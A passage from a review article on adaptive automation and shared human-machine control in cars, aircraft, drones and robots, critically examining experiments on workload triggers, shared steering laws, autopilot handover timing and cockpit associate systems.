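In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used the same index in a task closer to a pilot's job. Forty students did the tracking task, managed resources and watched an automated system for failures. For half of them, EEG triggered the switching. The other half got switching schedules taken from people in the first group. The trigger made no significant difference to performance on any task. However, participants with a more complacent attitude to automation had better situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening) when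 their own EEG controlled the switching.

This weakens the case for the NASA approach. A pilot watching an autopilot does not need to hold the controls to keep the aircraft on course, so the main reason to hand back work is to keep the pilot ready for a failure. The study by Bailey and colleagues tested whether people detected failures, and the EEG trigger did not significantly improve detection.

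In their second experiment, half of the participants could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds, while the others got the same schedules of automation without a button. Those with the button managed resources less well and reported higher workload, probably because deciding when to ask for help was one more task. This is a reason not to rely on an overloaded person to request help, but it is not evidence that an EEG trigger would improve their performance.

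A 2007 experiment with operators of uninhabited aircraft found clearer benefits. A neural network estimated workload from physiological signals in real time, and help started when the estimate was high. Operators performed better with this help than with no help or help at random times. The improvement was larger when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered help separately for each operator instead of using a group average. Like Prinzel's study, this experiment supports individual timing, but neither study included a group with constant help.

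An experiment published in 2009 compared two kinds of automated support for people supervising several uninhabited vehicles. One helped operators whatever their performance, while the other helped only if they failed to notice enough changes on their displays. Both improved situation awareness and change detection and reduced workload, but the selective support did better on change detection and workload.

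In that experiment, mistakes triggered the help, so the system did not have to infer workload from the body. But this means help cannot start until the person has missed something. That may be acceptable if they missed a minor change on a map, but not if they missed a stopped lorry.

### A workload trigger for drone operators

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes a system that varies the help it offers according to workload. Participants supervised a simulated swarm of drones, searched for vehicles and read incoming messages. An indicator based on their behaviour and physiological signals placed their workload on a five-level scale.

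At level 4, the system flashed unread messages and areas without drones. This directed the operator's attention but left the decisions to them. At level 5, it also marked the positions of possible targets on the map, sent drones to empty areas and locked on to vehicles. These actions relieved the operator of more work, but a mistake could do more damage. Under the cost rule, the system would therefore need stronger evidence of overload before taking them.

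Rauffet compared 24 people who used the system with participants in an earlier experiment who had no help. Those who used the system processed messages better, detected a larger share of vehicles and followed the prescribed procedures more closely, but they did not neutralise significantly more vehicles. They spent less time at workload level 4, but no less at level 5.

Rauffet attributes the mixed effect on workload to the task. Operators who find more vehicles have more vehicles to deal with, so better performance can create more work. A system that only tried to keep workload low might therefore discourage a productive search. The designer has to decide whether to prioritize the operator's comfort or the mission's success, and set the system's penalties accordingly.

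The experiment does not show that the workload trigger was useful. Flashing an unread message would probably help most people notice it, whatever their workload. No group got the same help constantly or at random, so the improvement could be due entirely to the help itself, regardless of when it was given. Differences between the two groups of participants could also have contributed.

### The same help with two different triggers

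The robot-arm experiment by Liang and colleagues more carefully separated the effect of the help from the effect of its trigger. Thirty people picked up blocks, placed test tubes in a rack, and used both arms to put a block into a tube. Ten had no help. The other twenty had the same automatic movements, triggered by the geometry of the task for ten of them and by the operator's estimated state for the other ten. Afterwards, participants watched recordings and labelled how they had felt, where "productive" meant focused or happy.

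| Measure | No help | Triggered by geometry | Triggered by estimated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive labels | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Adverse labels | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Average share of the test-tube task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |

The 39.7% increase in productive labels that Liang and colleagues emphasise compares state-triggered help with no help. The increase was about 11% compared with the same help using a geometric trigger. The state-triggered group also had more adverse labels than the geometric-trigger group and completed the least of the test-tube task. With only ten people per group, any of these differences could be due to chance.

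It is also unclear whether the help came when people were struggling. The software's estimates matched the participants' own labels in only 25.9% of cases. Since people were focused most of the time, always answering "focused" would probably have scored higher. Triggering help only required detecting that someone was in an adverse state, not which one, but Liang and colleagues do not report how accurately the software did this. A further group given help at random times would have shown whether using the estimates made any difference.

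Some participants who had geometry-triggered help missed the on-screen messages announcing it and briefly struggled with the system for control. Even well-timed help can disturb a person who does not realise it has started.

Evidence from aviation is scarce too. Vogl and colleagues examined 133 papers from 2014 to 2023 and found only 13 that applied adaptive automation. Most of the others were reviews or design proposals. The 13 systems varied so much that their efficiency was hard to compare.

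### Planning more than one step ahead

The cost rule considers only the present decision. A warning also changes what happens next, because it may bring the driver's attention back and their reaction may reveal whether they were distracted. A POMDP can include these effects. Its solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every belief the system might hold. The policy minimises the total expected cost, V:

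V(b) = minimum over actions of [cost now + expected V(next belief)]

For each observation the system might make after the action, it calculates what its belief would become and the cost of continuing from there. The expectation is the average of these costs, weighted by the probability of each observation.

With the earlier belief of 0.84 and a hazard ahead, immediate steering has an expected loss of 0.16 × 9 = 1.44. The system could instead sound a warning, watch for a reaction and steer only if there is none. For this example, we assume that 90% of attentive drivers and 40% of distracted drivers would react in time. We also assume that the delay makes a necessary steering intervention less effective, with a loss of 0.5. A needless warning still has a loss of 1.

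| Driver | Reaction to the warning | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | Reacts | 0.336 | 0 |
| Distracted | Does not react | 0.504 | 0.5 for late steering |
| Attentive | Reacts | 0.144 | 1 for a needless warning |
| Attentive | Does not react | 0.016 | 10 for a needless warning and needless steering |

The expected cost of warning first is (0.504 × 0.5) + (0.144 × 1) + (0.016 × 10), or about 0.56. This is much lower than 1.44, even though the belief was high enough to justify steering at once. If the driver does not react, the belief in distraction rises to about 0.97 and the system has better grounds for steering.

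Warning the driver first is worthwhile only if there is enough time. If the penalty for the delay were more than about 2.25, three-quarters of the benefit of steering, it would be better to steer immediately. The best action therefore depends on both the driver's state and the conventional measure, time to collision.

The calculation also requires a model of how people react to each action. If distracted drivers responded to warnings much less often than the designer assumed, the policy would waste time on warnings. A real system would need response probabilities for many combinations of traffic and human state, which makes a POMDP harder to test than a fixed limit.

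### Predicting whether the driver can stay safe

*Semiautonomous Vehicular Control Using Driver Modeling* (Shia, Gao and colleagues, 2014) uses a driver model to predict steering, with the aim of avoiding the excessive caution of controllers that treat the driver as a disturbance. Those controllers have to allow for so many possible paths that they can predict only a short way ahead.

One system predicts what the driver is likely to do next from the driver's posture and earlier driving data. This narrows the set of possible future paths. The system leaves the steering alone if the driver is likely to stay safe, and corrects the driver's input if the predicted paths lead to danger. How strongly it should push against the driver's hands is a separate problem.

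Two cars may approach a bend at the same speed and in the same position, one driver with both hands on the wheel and the other holding a phone. The second driver's earlier behaviour suggests that the car will drift wide, so a system that monitors the driver can intervene before the car leaves the lane. A conventional system would detect no difference between the two cars until their paths diverged.

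Shia and colleagues tested the approach with several drivers and found that posture data made the predictions more informative and the interventions more useful. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, but they did not measure crashes on public roads. The predictions also depend on past behaviour, so they are least reliable when a driver does something missing from the data, for example because of a sudden illness.

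### Planning for trust

Other planners are designed to change the person's state. *Human Trust-Based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) uses a POMDP to choose how much a decision aid should explain. In the experiment, a robot searched buildings and advised participants whether they needed heavy protective armour to enter. The system updated its estimates of two hidden states, the participant's trust and workload, based on whether the participant followed the advice and how long they took to respond.

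More information can help a person notice bad advice, but it also takes time to read. The policy therefore varied the amount shown according to estimated trust and workload. Details that reveal a mistake may be worth the extra effort for someone who trusts the robot too much, while a shorter display may work better for someone who is already overloaded. Akash and colleagues compared three policies with an aid that did not adapt, and found that adapting the display could improve how well the person and machine performed together.

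The comparison with a fixed display is useful because it tests the adaptation itself. But participants had time to consider the robot's advice, and a driver about to hit something would not. The method seems better suited to decisions made in advance, such as how fully a car should explain a planned lane change.

*Trust-Based Route Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) applies similar planning to a whole journey. Its POMDP treats the passenger's trust as a hidden state that changes as the car deals with events on the road. An online study with 100 people supplied data on how trust changed and when people would take over. The planner could choose a slightly longer route if the shorter one was likely to reduce trust and lead the person to intervene.

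In a driving simulator with 22 participants, those on the trust-based route generally gave more positive answers after the drive than those on a route planned without regard to trust. Their answers are evidence of a better experience, but not of greater safety. A route that avoids everything the car handles badly could also lead people to trust the car too much. A planner designed for safety would have to keep trust in line with the car's abilities, even if passengers would be happier trusting it more.

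### When neither the person nor the machine can cope

All of these rules assume that the system has some useful help to offer. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a framework that also considers what the car can do. It scores how much of the driver's capacity is available, from 0 to 1, and gives the vehicle's automation a similar score. Each deficit is 1 minus the score. For a road of a given complexity, the framework combines them:

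cumulative deficit = driver deficit + vehicle deficit − 1

If the result is negative, driver and car together have more capacity than the task requires, assuming they cooperate perfectly. Suppose a tired driver scores 0.4 and the car scores 0.7. Their deficits are 0.6 and 0.3, so the cumulative deficit is 0.6 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.1. If heavy rain then disables some of the automation and lowers the car's score to 0.5, the cumulative deficit rises to +0.1. Neither giving the driver more work nor turning on more automation is then safe, so the car should prepare to stop.

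The framework has not been tested experimentally, and it does not specify how to calculate the complexity of a road or choose the best level of automation when there is capacity to spare. Adding the scores may also hide important differences. A car that steers well but cannot detect a cyclist does not compensate for a driver who has stopped looking, however high the total score. A practical system would have to check that the driver or the car can perform each necessary part of the task.

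## Sharing the steering wheel or the control stick

When a system helps, it has to combine its actions with the person's. In traded control, the person and the machine pass the whole task back and forth, as when a pilot engages the autopilot and later takes over again. In shared control, they act on the same control at the same time. For example, a driver and an assistance system may both turn the steering wheel, and the car follows the result.

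In the debate paper *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) count control as shared only if the human and the machine could each do the task alone under the right conditions. This excludes a lane departure warning, because only the driver steers. It also excludes the computers that stabilise some fighter aircraft, because a pilot could not fly those aircraft unaided. A driver can also share one control and trade another, for example by steering together with the car while cruise control alone manages the speed. Even a specialist review of more than 200 works, *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* by Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), swaps the definitions of shared and traded control.

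### Two torques on one wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver can feel what the machine is trying to do. A simple steering law is:

total torque = driver torque + a × K × (desired angle − actual angle)

The desired angle comes from the path the machine has planned. K sets how much torque the machine adds for each degree of difference, and a is the machine's authority, from 0 to 1. The tyres also add torque, which the example below leaves out.

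Suppose K × (desired angle − actual angle) is 2 newton metres (N·m) to the left, while the driver pulls to the right with 1.5 N·m. At a = 1, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 N·m to the left. At a = 0.3, the machine contributes only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 N·m, so the total is 0.9 N·m to the right. The two torques balance at a = 0.75.

Even when the machine has full authority, the driver can keep it from completing the planned correction. The machine's torque falls as the wheel turns left and the angle error shrinks, so if the driver keeps pulling against it with 1.5 N·m, the wheel settles after a quarter of that correction.

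Cars without a mechanical link between wheel and tyres can blend the two commands in software instead. Wang and colleagues give the usual formula:

steering command = λ × driver's command + (1 − λ) × machine's command

In a blend with λ at 0.5, if the driver steers 10 degrees left and the machine commands 20 degrees right, the car steers 5 degrees right even though the driver's hands turn left. Under the torque law, the driver's full effort always acts on the steering, and the driver feels any conflict with the machine's command. A blend can reduce the driver's contribution to zero, which is useful if the driver has fainted but dangerous if the machine is wrong.

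### Letting the driver's state set the authority

With a fixed a, haptic shared control is conventional automation. It responds to the driver's hands, but a slack grip feels the same to the motor whether the driver trusts the machine or has fallen asleep. A state-aware version could raise the authority with b, the estimated probability that the driver is distracted:

a = 0.3 + 0.7 × b

The table applies this rule to the four beliefs from the earlier two-state filter. For simplicity, the driver's pull and the angle error are the same as in the steering example.

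| Second | Chance of distraction | Authority, a | Machine's torque | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.30 N·m | Driver prevails by 0.20 N·m |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.78 N·m | Machine prevails by 0.28 N·m |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.17 N·m | Driver prevails by 0.33 N·m |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.82 N·m | Driver prevails by 0.68 N·m |

The wheel would start to turn left at second 2 and right again at second 3, although nothing on the road had changed. Such jumps are dangerous because people adjust their muscles to the resistance they feel. A driver holding the wheel still with 1.5 N·m against an equal push will swing it to the right if that push suddenly stops.

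The designer can limit how fast *a* may change. With a limit of 0.5 per second, a fall from 1 to 0.3 takes at least 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 42 metres. This rate is gentle on a driver who has just looked up, but too slow if the machine is steering towards a cyclist it has not detected.

Wang and colleagues describe several ways to set the weight. Sentouh and colleagues converted the stepwise output of a drowsiness monitor into a continuously varying share of control. Other designs use a U-shaped curve that gives the most help when the driver is doing very little or a great deal, since both may be signs of trouble. One of these designs judges activity by steering angle, which is doubtful because an alert driver on a straight motorway hardly steers at all.

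The machine can also use its own steering to check the driver's state. *Driver Assistance System With a Dual Control Scheme* (Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, 2016) describes a system that does this, tested in a driving simulator. When the car is about to leave its lane, the system makes only part of the necessary correction and gives the driver a limited time to complete it. If the driver does so, the driver keeps control. If not, the system is designed to treat this as a sign that the driver has not understood the situation, probably because of drowsiness, and it makes the rest of the correction itself.

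This follows the same logic as warning first and steering only if the driver does not react. The partial correction gives the system time to test the driver's response without letting the car drift further. However, a single correct response is weak evidence of alertness, because a drowsy driver may correct the steering by reflex and then nod off again.

### Three ways to divide the steering

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2020) compared haptic shared control with two kinds of traded control. Eleven people aged 23 to 40 drove a simple simulator at a constant 10 metres per second. Ten obstacles stood on the centre line of the road, and each appeared only when the car came within 40 metres, which left about four seconds to avoid it. In every run, the driver could not see two of the obstacles, the automation could not detect another two, and both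 could detect the other six.

The same path-planning software steered in all three schemes:

- In haptic shared control, the driver kept both hands on the wheel and the motor applied torque throughout, weakly enough for the driver to override it.
- In "autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over.
- In "active safety", the driver steered, and the automation seized the wheel with a stronger torque when it predicted a collision.

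Each person made three runs with each scheme, so each scheme faced 330 obstacles. The table shows how many the car hit.

| Scheme | Visible to both (198) | Invisible to driver (66) | Undetected by automation (66) | All (330) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 (1.8%) |
| Autopilot | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 (3.0%) |
| Active safety | 3 | 19 | 0 | 22 (6.7%) |

A driver or an automated system working alone hit every obstacle it could not see, so a partner helped a great deal. However, drivers alone hit none of the 264 obstacles they could see, and the automation alone hit none of the 24 it could see. Together they hit nine of the 594 that both could see, so adding a partner also caused some collisions.

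Those extra collisions matter because the experiment made faults far more common than they are on real roads. A driver who overlooks one obstacle in 1,000 would hit that one when driving alone. With haptic shared control, at the measured rates, the car would almost always avoid that obstacle but would hit about five of the other 999. This estimate is based on a single collision in 198, so the true rate could be much lower, but the experiment cannot show that sharing control makes ordinary driving safer.

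Drivers hit the fewest obstacles with haptic shared control, but the overall difference between the schemes was not statistically significant (p = 0.398). Active safety clearly did worse than the others when the driver could not see the obstacle. Participants often refused to let go of the wheel when it turned for no reason they could see, and some kept the car on a collision course. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer haptic shared control partly because driving was smoother with it. When drivers avoided an obstacle, they strayed an average of 2.48 metres from the centre line with haptic shared control, compared with 2.63 metres with autopilot and 2.74 metres with active safety.

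None of the schemes estimated the driver's state. Even if an active safety system had detected with a gaze camera that the driver was looking straight at the road, the driver might still have resisted the intervention, having looked and seen nothing. The driver lacked a reason for the intervention, which the system could have provided by marking the hidden obstacle on the windscreen.

### Share or trade?

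De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated shared control in front of students for ten years before writing their paper. Abbink defends shared control for as long as the driver remains responsible for the car. He argues that drivers who feel every steering correction stay involved, learn where the automation performs poorly and can respond at once when it fails. His best evidence is a 2008 simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, whereas everyone who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

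De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that shared control achieves little the rest of the time. In one simulator study, it reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. Software keeps a car in the middle of its lane more accurately than people do, so he sees no reason to involve the driver. He also expects that when the driver and the system steer differently, for example over a lane change, they will push against each other until one gives way or the driver switches the system off.

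His strongest figures come from a later Michigan experiment on swerving to avoid a pedestrian. There, the traded version disconnected the steering wheel during the manoeuvre, so the driver could not interfere. Assuming that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest, De Winter calculates the following collisions per 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
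|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared, with weak guidance | 228 |

The 99% is his assumption, and it covers only real emergencies. A system that disconnects the wheel must also avoid swerving when there is no pedestrian, and these figures do not cover that. Still, they help explain the earlier result for active safety, which failed largely because drivers could hold the wheel against it. Disconnecting the wheel removes that problem, but it also removes the driver's ability to correct a mistake.

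Petermeijer, the moderator, accuses both sides of picking convenient results. He points out that drivers using shared control may keep their hands on the wheel while their minds wander, and that there is little evidence either way. In a test-track study, he and his colleagues used the same software for traded and shared control to guide a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers switched the automation off when they took over. With shared control, they could steer away while the automation stayed on, but they had to push against the motor. Drivers preferred shared control.

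Both sides agree that the choice between sharing and trading control depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a motorway, automation makes few mistakes and can alert the driver long before it needs them, so trading works well. In busier traffic, it may fail without notice, and a driver who is already steering can correct it sooner. In the most complex city traffic, the driver may have to steer alone. De Winter and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical curves of performance against complexity. Abbink also accepts trading once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility, as with the complete transfer of control in Level 3 cars.

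The debate mostly assumes that the driver is able to drive. Traffic complexity alone cannot determine whether a car should share control, because a sleeping driver cannot share it in any traffic. A state-aware car could share the steering with an attentive driver and take over fully from an unresponsive one, if it could tell the two apart.

### Pilots and autopilots

Abbink concedes that traded control has worked in airliners, where crews train extensively, fly in pairs and usually have more time. The weak point is the sudden disconnection, as on Air France flight 447. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, try to improve its timing with a quantity called capacity for maneuver, which is how much further the aircraft's control surfaces can still move:

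remaining capacity = 1 − (size of the current command ÷ the largest possible command)

If an elevator can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is using 15, a quarter of its capacity remains. When none remains, the autopilot cannot respond to any further disturbance that requires more elevator movement in that direction.

In Eraslan and colleagues' takeover scheme, the autopilot flies until this capacity changes abnormally fast, at a rate more than about three standard deviations from its average in normal flight. An alert then tells the pilot to take over. They call this shared control, but acknowledge that control is traded from the autopilot to the pilot. The trigger depends only on the aircraft, so the alert would come at the same moment whether the pilot was rested or exhausted.

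Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tried the scheme with a joystick and a desktop screen. They had to keep a moving dot, which stood for the aircraft's nose, inside a target circle after a severe fault changed how the aircraft responded.

| Alert | Delay after the fault | Tracking error | Rise in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 |
| Based on remaining capacity | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |
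| Late | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

In a simulation in which the autopilot kept control, the error was 478, so taking over helped. The capacity-based alert gave the smoothest transition, but its overall error was not significantly lower than with an immediate alert. With a milder fault and only three participants, the smoothness advantage disappeared. Participants reacted within about a second because they were waiting for the sound. The MAX review panel found the same weakness in test pilots' reaction times.

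The supervisory scheme leaves the autopilot in control throughout. The pilot sets a number, μ, that decides how far the autopilot must stay from the limits of the control surfaces. Whenever it asks for more than a chosen threshold, the software reduces the request:

command sent = (autopilot's request + μ × threshold) ÷ (1 + μ)

If the threshold is 75% of full movement and the autopilot commands 95%, the software sends 85% at μ = 1 and 79% at μ = 4. A higher μ keeps more movement in reserve for the next problem but makes the aircraft follow its intended path less closely, so the pilot has to judge which matters more.

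Ten of the same participants supervised a simulated F-16 whose control surfaces were reduced to 20% and later 15% of their normal effect. The aircraft followed its course better and kept more capacity in reserve than with three autopilots working alone. However, the participants had learned suitable values of μ in training, and a coloured line on the screen showed them how severe each failure was. One autopilot used a fixed μ of 50, while participants could choose at most 20. The experiment does not show that the participants did better than a simple program with the same information would have.

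Eraslan and colleagues also report better results when software, standing in for the pilot, supplied an estimate of how much effectiveness the control surfaces had lost. The estimate had a built-in error of 0.2. The improvement shows that the information is valuable, but it doesn't show that pilots can provide it under pressure.

### Comparing where pilot and machine look

Air-Guardian, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses the pilot's state. It compares what the pilot looks at with the parts of the scene that most influence a neural network flying the same aircraft (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*). An eye tracker records the pilot's gaze. An algorithm traces the network's command back through its layers to produce a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas with the greatest effect on that command.

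Another layer of the software compares the two and decides who flies. According to Tech Briefs, the human steers while both pay attention to the same thing, and the computer takes over if the human becomes distracted or misses something. MIT News reports that this lets the system respond to early signs of risk, whereas a traditional autopilot intervenes only once the aircraft breaches a safety limit.

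The network gives cockpit gaze tracking a reference that changes with the scene, which it otherwise lacks. But the comparison also means that the network's saliency map determines what counts as worth looking at. If a pilot notices a small drone that the network has missed, the pilot will look somewhere the map does not highlight. The rule will then classify the pilot as distracted and transfer control to the machine just when the pilot has information that the machine lacks.

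A saliency map also differs from human attention. It shows which pixels affected the network's output, not whether the network interpreted them correctly. The pilot and the network may focus on the same patch of runway and both miss a vehicle crossing it. Yin and colleagues tested the system with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a real quadrotor drone, under conditions very different from those in a crewed cockpit.

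### Actions the person can no longer take

A system that acts on its own estimate of what matters can also restrict the person without the person noticing or the system detecting it. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) shows this mathematically for a common method of helping people operate robots. The software has a fixed list of possible goals. It treats each joystick movement as evidence about which goal the person wants, then chooses the action with the best expected result across all the goals. The person's input changes the software's estimate of the goal but never moves the robot directly.

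One consequence is that the software becomes too confident. If each input doubles the odds in favour of goal A, ten inputs raise them from even to 1,024 to 1. A person who then changes their mind needs ten inputs towards goal B to make the odds even again. Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the old evidence by a number below 1 at every step, so that it fades. With a factor of 0.8, three inputs towards B would be enough to make it the more likely goal.

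Fading does not solve the other problem, that some actions become impossible. A powered wheelchair on an open floor might have only two listed goals, a door and a desk. Whatever the user does with the joystick, the chair moves in a direction between the two until it reaches the straight line that joins them. The user can then stop it anywhere on that line by balancing the probabilities the software assigns to the door and the desk, but cannot drive to the window. With three goals, the chair can stop anywhere inside the triangle they form, but not outside it.

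Aronson and Short did not test this on users, but they think the loss of direct control may explain why people often dislike such assistance even when it makes them faster. The same limit would apply to a car that only chose between keeping its lane and overtaking. A driver who wanted to stop on the hard shoulder because a passenger was ill could not steer there. Under the torque law the driver could, because their torque acts directly on the wheel, but at high authority the motor would resist throughout.

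## Cockpit assistants that manage tasks

Besides steering, a flight crew plans the route, talks to air traffic control, sets up the aircraft's systems and works through checklists. An autopilot only holds the targets the crew has selected, and a warning system responds to one kind of fault. Neither has information about what the flight as a whole requires next, or whether the crew is dealing with it.

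*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), gives the example of Qantas flight 32. An engine on the Airbus A380 failed after take-off from Singapore in November 2010, and debris damaged many other systems. The crew dealt with alerts for more than 90 minutes. The alerting system often prompted them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The crew found a workable plan for landing only after they stopped following the alerts and worked out which systems still functioned.

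During an engine fire on an American Airlines flight in 2007, the crew interrupted the fire checklist several times, for example to tell the flight attendants that they were turning back. This delayed critical steps such as shutting off fuel to the engine, which contributed to further failures. A fire alarm can't show that the crew has left the checklist unfinished.

Developers call an assistant that follows the whole mission an associate system. Its software contains a plan of the mission, divided into tasks, and compares this plan with evidence of what the crew is doing. If the crew has overlooked a task, the system can remind them, make the task easier or do it for them. The systems in the EEG-triggered experiments could detect that a person needed help, but not which task was causing the trouble.

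### The American associates

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Pilot's Associate programme in the mid-1980s for single-seat fighters. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a set of cooperating programs. Two assessed the outside situation and the aircraft's own systems, two made plans, and one managed what the pilot saw. The software inferred the pilot's intentions from the mission plan, the pilot's actions and what the aircraft could do, without using sensors on the pilot's body.

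Pilots decided in advance which actions the associate could take on its own. In one simulation, it detected that fuel was not transferring between tanks and traced the problem to a stuck valve. The pilot had authorised it to act in such cases, so it operated the valve and then reported what it had done. Pilots could ignore its suggestions, but they could not ask for its reasons or correct its assessment of the situation.

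The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a programme of about $80 million for two-pilot attack helicopters, gave crews more control. Its software estimated their intentions by comparing their actions with templates of known tasks (Miller, 1999, *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*). For example, if the pilot swerved, swung the weapons round and began transmitting, it could infer that the crew was under fire, even from small arms that the helicopter's sensors could not detect. It then replaced navigation symbols on the map with threat symbols and zoomed in on the danger.

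The program also chose who should do each task, from options the crew had approved beforehand. It might assign a report on an enemy position to the copilot alone, to the software with the copilot's approval, or to the software alone. It scored the options partly on the workload each would create. Four small buttons showed the inferred phase of the mission and the most important current task for each pilot and for the software. If an inference was wrong, a pilot could press its button and change it.

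Four two-person crews tested the system in a simulator in early 1998. More than 90 test flights in a modified Apache helicopter followed, according to *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006). Mosier and colleagues report that pilots in simulated missions with the American associates generally liked how the associates managed information and rarely disagreed with their suggestions. The pilots also felt that the associates usually reduced their workload, except when priorities changed quickly and handing over tasks became extra work.

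The low rate of disagreement could mean that the advice was good or that pilots accepted it without checking. Mosier and colleagues warn that an associate may encourage pilots to rely on it uncritically if it presents its assessment and recommendation together and gives them no way to examine the reasoning.

### Mistakes and changes of plan

A pilot who departs from the plan may have made a mistake or may have changed the plan for a good reason. In the 1990s, German researchers led by Reiner Onken tried to distinguish the two with their Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY). It monitored the flight's progress, inferred the pilot's intentions and pointed out actions that did not fit the situation. It could also exchange spoken messages with the crew. CASSY later developed into the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), for air force transport missions.

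*Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes two models of the pilot in CAMA. One represented correct behaviour according to handbooks and air traffic rules, while the other learned the individual pilot's habits. CAMA combined these with data on terrain, weather, aircraft systems and enemy threats. When the pilot's behaviour differed from the models' predictions, the software compared it with the mission's goals and classified it as an error or as intentional.

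Suppose a pilot turns off the planned route. If the turn leads around a newly reported missile site, it fits the goal of surviving the mission, so CAMA would treat it as intentional and update its plan. If the turn leads towards high ground for no apparent reason, CAMA would warn the pilot and propose a correction. A conventional navigation system would treat both turns simply as deviations from the route. However, CAMA could misclassify an error as intentional and adapt its plan when it should have warned the pilot.

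In simulator trials in 1997 and 1998, ten German air force pilots each flew a mission three times. Missile sites appeared, the exit route changed and controllers redirected the aircraft to a new destination. CAMA could calculate a new low-risk route within seconds, which the pilot could accept, change or reject. The pilots rated CAMA as improving safety, efficiency and their chances of survival. Test flights in a research aircraft followed in March 2000. *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, a review by Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), concludes that simulations demonstrated better safety and effectiveness, but the results that Lenz and Onken present are pilots' opinions.

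### How much authority the pilot grants

Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, from the early 2000s, added measurements of the pilot's body and brain. One module monitored the pilot's mental state, a second assessed the mission, and a third divided the work between pilot and machine. If the pilot became disoriented, the system could warn the pilot, suggest a correction or temporarily take control.

The pilot could set the machine's authority through a six-level scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. At the lowest level, the machine did nothing. At the second it gave advice only when asked, and at the third it offered advice unprompted. At the fourth it acted only if the pilot approved, at the fifth it acted unless the pilot objected, and at the sixth it acted automatically. A pilot could, for example, let the machine release decoys automatically but only advise on the route. Causse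 and colleagues value the project as an early concept but report no trial results.

### A third crew member for helicopters

*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) gives the most detailed recent account of an associate. The associate supports the two pilots of a military transport helicopter. The commander also directs several reconnaissance drones, so the other pilot does more of the flying and systems management.

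The software contains a model of every task the crew can do, including its steps, how long it takes, the mental effort it requires and how far the machine could automate it. To identify the current tasks, the software tracks each pilot's gaze, use of the controls and speech. For instance, a pilot who moves the controls while speaking on the intercom is probably flying and talking to the other pilot. The software counts a task as current if the combined evidence gives it a belief above 0.5.

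The system then estimates workload from the demands of those tasks. It divides mental effort into eight types, such as seeing where things are, understanding speech and using the hands. Two tasks that need the same type interfere with each other more than two that do not. In simplified form:

workload = sum of all task demands + a penalty for each pair of demands that compete

Suppose, for illustration, that flying a take-off and finding the helicopter's position on a map each have a visual demand of 3, and that combining them adds a penalty of 2. The total is 8. If the pilot listened to a radio message with a demand of 3 instead of using the map, and the penalty for combining sight and hearing was 0.5, the total would be 6.5. With a threshold of 7, only the first combination would count as overload.

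This method also identifies which tasks are causing the overload. But it estimates the load from the tasks, so a rested pilot and an exhausted one would get the same score for the same work. *Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, a later description of the research at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, includes physiological measurements, which could help distinguish them.

To predict overload, the software breaks the mission plan into small tasks, places them on a timeline and calculates the workload at each point. In one simulated mission, the commander was busy with one drone and forgot to send another to scout the next part of the route. The software predicted that planning the scouting task on top of his current one would overload him, so it had the mission planner propose the task and accepted the proposal automatically because it was urgent.

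The system considers helping when the crew neglects a task, when it predicts overload or when something unexpected happens. It then decides how much to do:

1. If the crew is already working on the problem, it does not intervene.
2. If they are not, but could manage the problem along with their other tasks, it shows a message and highlights the relevant items on the display.
3. If the extra task would overload them, it makes the work easier, either by offering the solution at the press of a button or by automating more of the task.
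4. If they cannot cope and the risk is high, it does the task itself, announces this aloud and adds it to a list on the display.

### The forgotten checklist

One episode from the trial shows how these rules work. A heavily loaded helicopter was taking off as enemy troops approached from the south. Its planned route ran south-west and then turned sharply north, and the pilot had to exceed the normal limit for continuous engine power to get off the ground. He also had to complete the after-take-off checklist immediately, because it switched on the electronic warfare system, which helps protect the helicopter from attack.

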